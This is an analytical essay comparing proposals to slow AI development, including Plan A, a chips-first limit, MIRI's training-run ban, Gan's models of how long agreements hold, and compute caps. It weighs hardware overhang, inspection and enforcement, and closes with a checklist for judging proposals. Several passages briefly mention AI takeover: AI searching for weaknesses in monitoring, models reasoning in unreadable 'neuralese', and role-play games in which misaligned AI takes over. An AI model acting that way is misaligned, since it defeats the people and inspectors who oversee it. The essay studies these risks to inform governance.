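The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal and would build up the most hardware. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and development then pauses until 2040. AI research is public, so dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The project puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5–20%.

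Most of the progress that Plan A allows comes from adding chips. Companies may look for better algorithms, but they have to publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The plan therefore builds up a reserve of chips and a reserve of published but banned methods.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says that the two countries could account for about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side's inspectors may audit. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

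The main safeguard against a sudden jump is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China would each build new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy what the other had built since signing it, returning both to roughly the compute they started with.

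Davidson, in his criticism for Forethought, doubts that this would work. With the compute that would have built up by 2033, an intelligence explosion might take only about two weeks, so inspectors who needed several days to notice a violation could be too late. Millions of expert-level AIs could also be looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Once inspectors found a violation, the other country would also have to act within days, before the cheater could defend its data centres or move its models elsewhere.

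His main concern is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country enforcing the deal has to strike first, and it expects to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

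China would have another reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so would put it much further behind. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has a little less than twice as much compute as China. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that its rival can't destroy, and the American advantage in those chips is ten to one.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

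Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, responded to some of these points in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects quick detection because the data centres would publish records of their research as it happened, and rival companies and governments would read them. He agrees that destroying data centres would be enormously expensive, and wants it to be, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He argues that if a violation didn't frighten a government enough to accept that expense, the danger would probably be smaller too.

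That last argument works only if governments judge the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his team's greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. It also doesn't account for hesitation, since a president who needed a week to decide could be right about the danger and still act too late.

### Limiting chips first

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If the deal broke down, the countries would need years to build the extra hardware. Developers would also have few unused software methods to apply, because they would have been using new ones all along.

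Apart from methods leaking to secret projects, the drawback he takes most seriously is that progress through software may be less safe. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, but a shortage of chips gives them more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was "a very reasonable alternative plan" but gave several reasons for preferring to add chips. He suspects that much of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, which can break existing safety methods, and that making a familiar kind larger adds less danger. Safe AI might also need ten times as much compute as unsafe AI, and a growing stock of chips would cover the difference. At the latest growth rate, the world's AI compute increases tenfold in about two and a half years.

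Both men also argue that their own approach is easier to reverse. Kokotajlo points out that people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. Davidson replies, in effect, that they won't destroy the data centre, because a government that began by adding chips would have to give up hugely valuable property to change course. A government that began by limiting chips could easily allow more later. He concludes that limiting chips is the better way to start, though he isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

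Davidson has the stronger argument about overhang. Plan A removes its hardware reserve only if a government makes a ruinous decision very quickly, and a limit on chips doesn't require such a decision. Kokotajlo's point about new kinds of AI is a good reason to also restrict the riskiest software research.

In an online discussion of Plan A, one participant wanted to go further and dismantle much of the chip industry, including the machines that make chip-making equipment. This would leave less unused hardware than any other approach. But as somebody replied, a secret project with 100,000 chips might matter a great deal in a world with hardly any data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

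### Restricting research as well

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out a stricter proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so new models would have to use less training compute than some models already available in 2025. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

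The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. The United States and China would lead it, but it would have to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

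Few new methods would accumulate under these rules, but chips could, because the agreement tracks new AI chips and monitors their use rather than closing the factories. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades, so the reserve of chips could become very large. They think the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it.

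The usual objection is that no such agreement would last that long. Alexander's examples in Astral Codex Ten are the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. Meanwhile, training would become too cheap for inspectors to find everyone doing it. Kokotajlo adds that if the official projects stop advancing, a secret one will eventually overtake them.

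In his team's role-playing exercises, some slowdowns ended at a bad time. About ten of the exercises began with the United States and China agreeing to something like Plan A, and according to 80,000 Hours, roughly two of these went wrong in the same way. The governments sharply cut the compute for AI development without monitoring its use, and researchers made little progress on alignment because few of them could work with the models. After a couple of years, a new American administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. So few games can't establish how likely this is, but they show that hardware can build up during a slowdown without much improvement in safety.

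Plan A is also vulnerable to this objection, since it has to last from 2029 to 2040 and would leave more unused hardware if it failed. Kokotajlo says he might support a shutdown instead if he became convinced that deals could hold for decades. Nate Soares, who prefers a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. But in a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

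### Why agreements weaken as compute grows

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long such a deal could hold. In the scenario, a leader and a follower both stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Their compute keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. By then it would have 16 times as much compute, which in Gan's model makes its own research four times as fast. Catch-up time would fall by only about half because the follower also copies from the leader, and extra chips don't speed up copying.

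The leader has to detect the cheating and respond before the follower catches up, so the inspectors' job gets harder every month. Gan puts a price on this with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

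If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of *m* per month and have *w* months to do it, the chance that they succeed is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, they need

*m* = 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Cost of monitoring |
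|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 of a planned 36-month pause if the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify that it does. The pause is then safer for both countries, so they have more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never begins. Cooperation also ends much sooner, in month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm.

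These dates depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. The standard is also low, because a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of not being caught. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need six times the detection rate on the first day, which in this example costs far more than either country would pay.

Gan's model reproduces a version of Davidson's worry about unwillingness. In the main example, the leader responds to cheating by resuming development. But when Gan replaces the invented risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather do nothing about cheating. The threat to resume development becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

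Plan A's five-year pause is meant to run from 2035 to 2040, with compute growing roughly 1.6× a year, compared with 4× in Gan's example. By a rough scaling of Gan's main result, cooperation would last four or five years at that slower rate instead of 19 months. But Plan A also lets other countries catch up, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are weaker. If compute didn't grow at all, catch-up time wouldn't fall, which is another argument for including chips in an agreement.

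### Doing safety research first

Growing compute can also make a slowdown safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a laboratory that normally uses half of its compute to make AI more capable and 5% for safety research. Suppose it spends a year on safety research alone while its compute quadruples. An eighth of its chips can then do what half of them did before:

share needed later = original share ÷ growth in compute = 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125.

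The laboratory can follow the same development path at the same speed, one year late, and has another three-eighths of its chips to use for safety. If compute grew 2.6-fold instead, it would need 19% of its chips.

Gan tests this idea against two promises a regulator might make. One limits the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month, and the other limits the delay to 12 months so that a rival can't take the lead. The final model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times, which takes about 17 months with every chip devoted to safety. They have 30 months, because development at full speed takes 18 and the regulator allows 12 more.

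For both of this plan's promises to hold, safety research must be at least about 70% as productive as Gan assumes. Even at that minimum, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Gan's assumption is inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the real productivity of safety research is unknown.

The safest version would be hard on the company, because all the spare chips go to safety research and customers get nothing for two years. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version that keeps both promises with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

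The spare chips would still be an overhang if the laboratory broke the rules. It could raise the share of its compute used for capability research from an eighth back to half, giving that research four times as many chips and letting the laboratory advance twice as fast. The limit on that share therefore has to stay in force after development resumes.

### Moving chips to other work

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit of this kind. AI companies would log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The companies would then move compute from capability research to safety work and serving customers.

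In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. After the change, capability research gets 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too short a delay to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or a shutdown.

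If a company caps the share of its compute that goes to capability research, rather than the amount, that research can still grow as total compute grows. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% initially reduces the compute for capability research to less than a quarter of its old level. But if the company's total compute triples every year, capability research returns to that level after about 16 months, or 18 months if total compute grows 2.6× a year.

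The reserve doesn't grow with time either. If the cap ended, the company could raise its capability research about 4.3-fold by moving chips back to it, whether the cap had lasted six months or six years. A fixed cap on the size of training runs, by contrast, leaves more hardware unused every year. The disadvantage is that the company could move the chips back very quickly, because they would already be in its own data centres.

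A milder rule could come first, limiting the share of compute that frontier companies use for research and training. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo guessed that this share is about half and suggested cutting it to 20%. He thinks this might slow AI progress by 25–50%, make AI cheaper for customers and require little government expertise to enforce.

Limits on compute don't encourage safer methods, so Lifland and colleagues also discuss capping the risk each company may create, as judged by assessors. Companies might then agree to use algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, because this would lower their assessed risk. Lifland and colleagues think a well-run version would be ideal, but risk estimates are subjective, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

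A risk ceiling can also backfire if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both race. It falls to 41% if the leader limits capability research to 5% of its compute and gives 25% to safety, but rises to 97% if the leader adopts a risk ceiling. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, and the follower then catches up, with equally dangerous models and less safety research. A limit on the share of compute spreads the delay over the whole period.

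### Ceilings that rise gradually

A government could also let the limit rise from the beginning. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the levels of capability where they need it. It recommends a tax on using AI above a certain level of capability and several layers of limits on research compute that adjust to circumstances, starting with a hard cap on the total. Under Plan A, the United States and China would together raise a ceiling on capability.

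The next table shows what would happen over three years if a government limited the largest training runs while the world's AI compute grew 2.6× a year. Without a limit, the largest runs would grow 5× a year. The last column gives the delay in training compute alone and leaves out improvements in methods, which would continue.

| Growth allowed in the largest runs | Size after three years | Hardware left unused | Delay |
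|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18× | 3 years |
| 1.5× a year | 3.4× | 5.2× | 2.2 years |
| 2× a year | 8× | 2.2× | 1.7 years |
| 2.6× a year | 18× | None | 1.2 years |

A ceiling that doubles every year gives more than half the delay of a complete freeze and leaves about an eighth as much hardware unused. If governments also held the growth of chips to 1.5× a year, they could let training runs grow at the same rate, get 2.2 years of delay and leave no extra hardware.

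Raising the ceiling only after a freeze uses up the backlog slowly, because chips keep accumulating while the ceiling rises. Suppose a government froze training for three years and then let the largest runs grow 5× a year, the normal rate. Developers would need nearly four and a half years to use up the 18-fold backlog. If the stock of chips stopped growing when the freeze ended, they would need less than two.

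A schedule helps only while somebody enforces it. If the limit ended abruptly, developers could immediately use any idle capacity. The table below compares how much capacity each design would leave idle three years after it begins.

| Design | What keeps growing | Extra capacity if it ended suddenly | What would slow its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips, and methods that developers may not use | Up to 100× in compute, plus the banned methods | Rivals destroying the new data centres |
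| Chips-first limit | Methods, which developers use | About 1.25× | Years of building |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, mostly for existing models | 5–18× | Taking chips back from customers and rebuilding research teams |
| 15% cap on capability research | Chips and methods | About 4× | Very little |
| Ceiling on training runs that doubles yearly | Chips and methods | About 2× | The time it takes to train a larger model |

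### A checklist for any proposal

1. **What may still grow, and how fast?** A proposal should give separate yearly rates for chips, algorithms and the compute that developers may use. The word "pause" leaves all three open.
2. **How much would be unused each year?** Agreements can fail at any time, so an estimate for the planned final day isn't enough.
3. **How soon could developers use it?** They could switch chips in their own data centres almost immediately, but would need about two years to build a very large new one.
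4. **Who could use it?** Three companies under inspection are easier to stop than 30 with the same chips and published methods.
5. **Is there time to catch a cheater?** Detection and response together have to take less time than the cheater needs to catch up, in the last year as well as the first.
6. **Would anyone carry out the threat?** The country that has to respond should lose less by acting than by waiting, and its leaders should be able to decide within the time available.
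7. **What happens the day after it ends?** If negotiators miss a deadline, a slowly rising limit should take over automatically.
8. **What will people do with the time?** A proposal should reserve compute for safety research and give researchers access to capable models, with a way for outsiders to check both.
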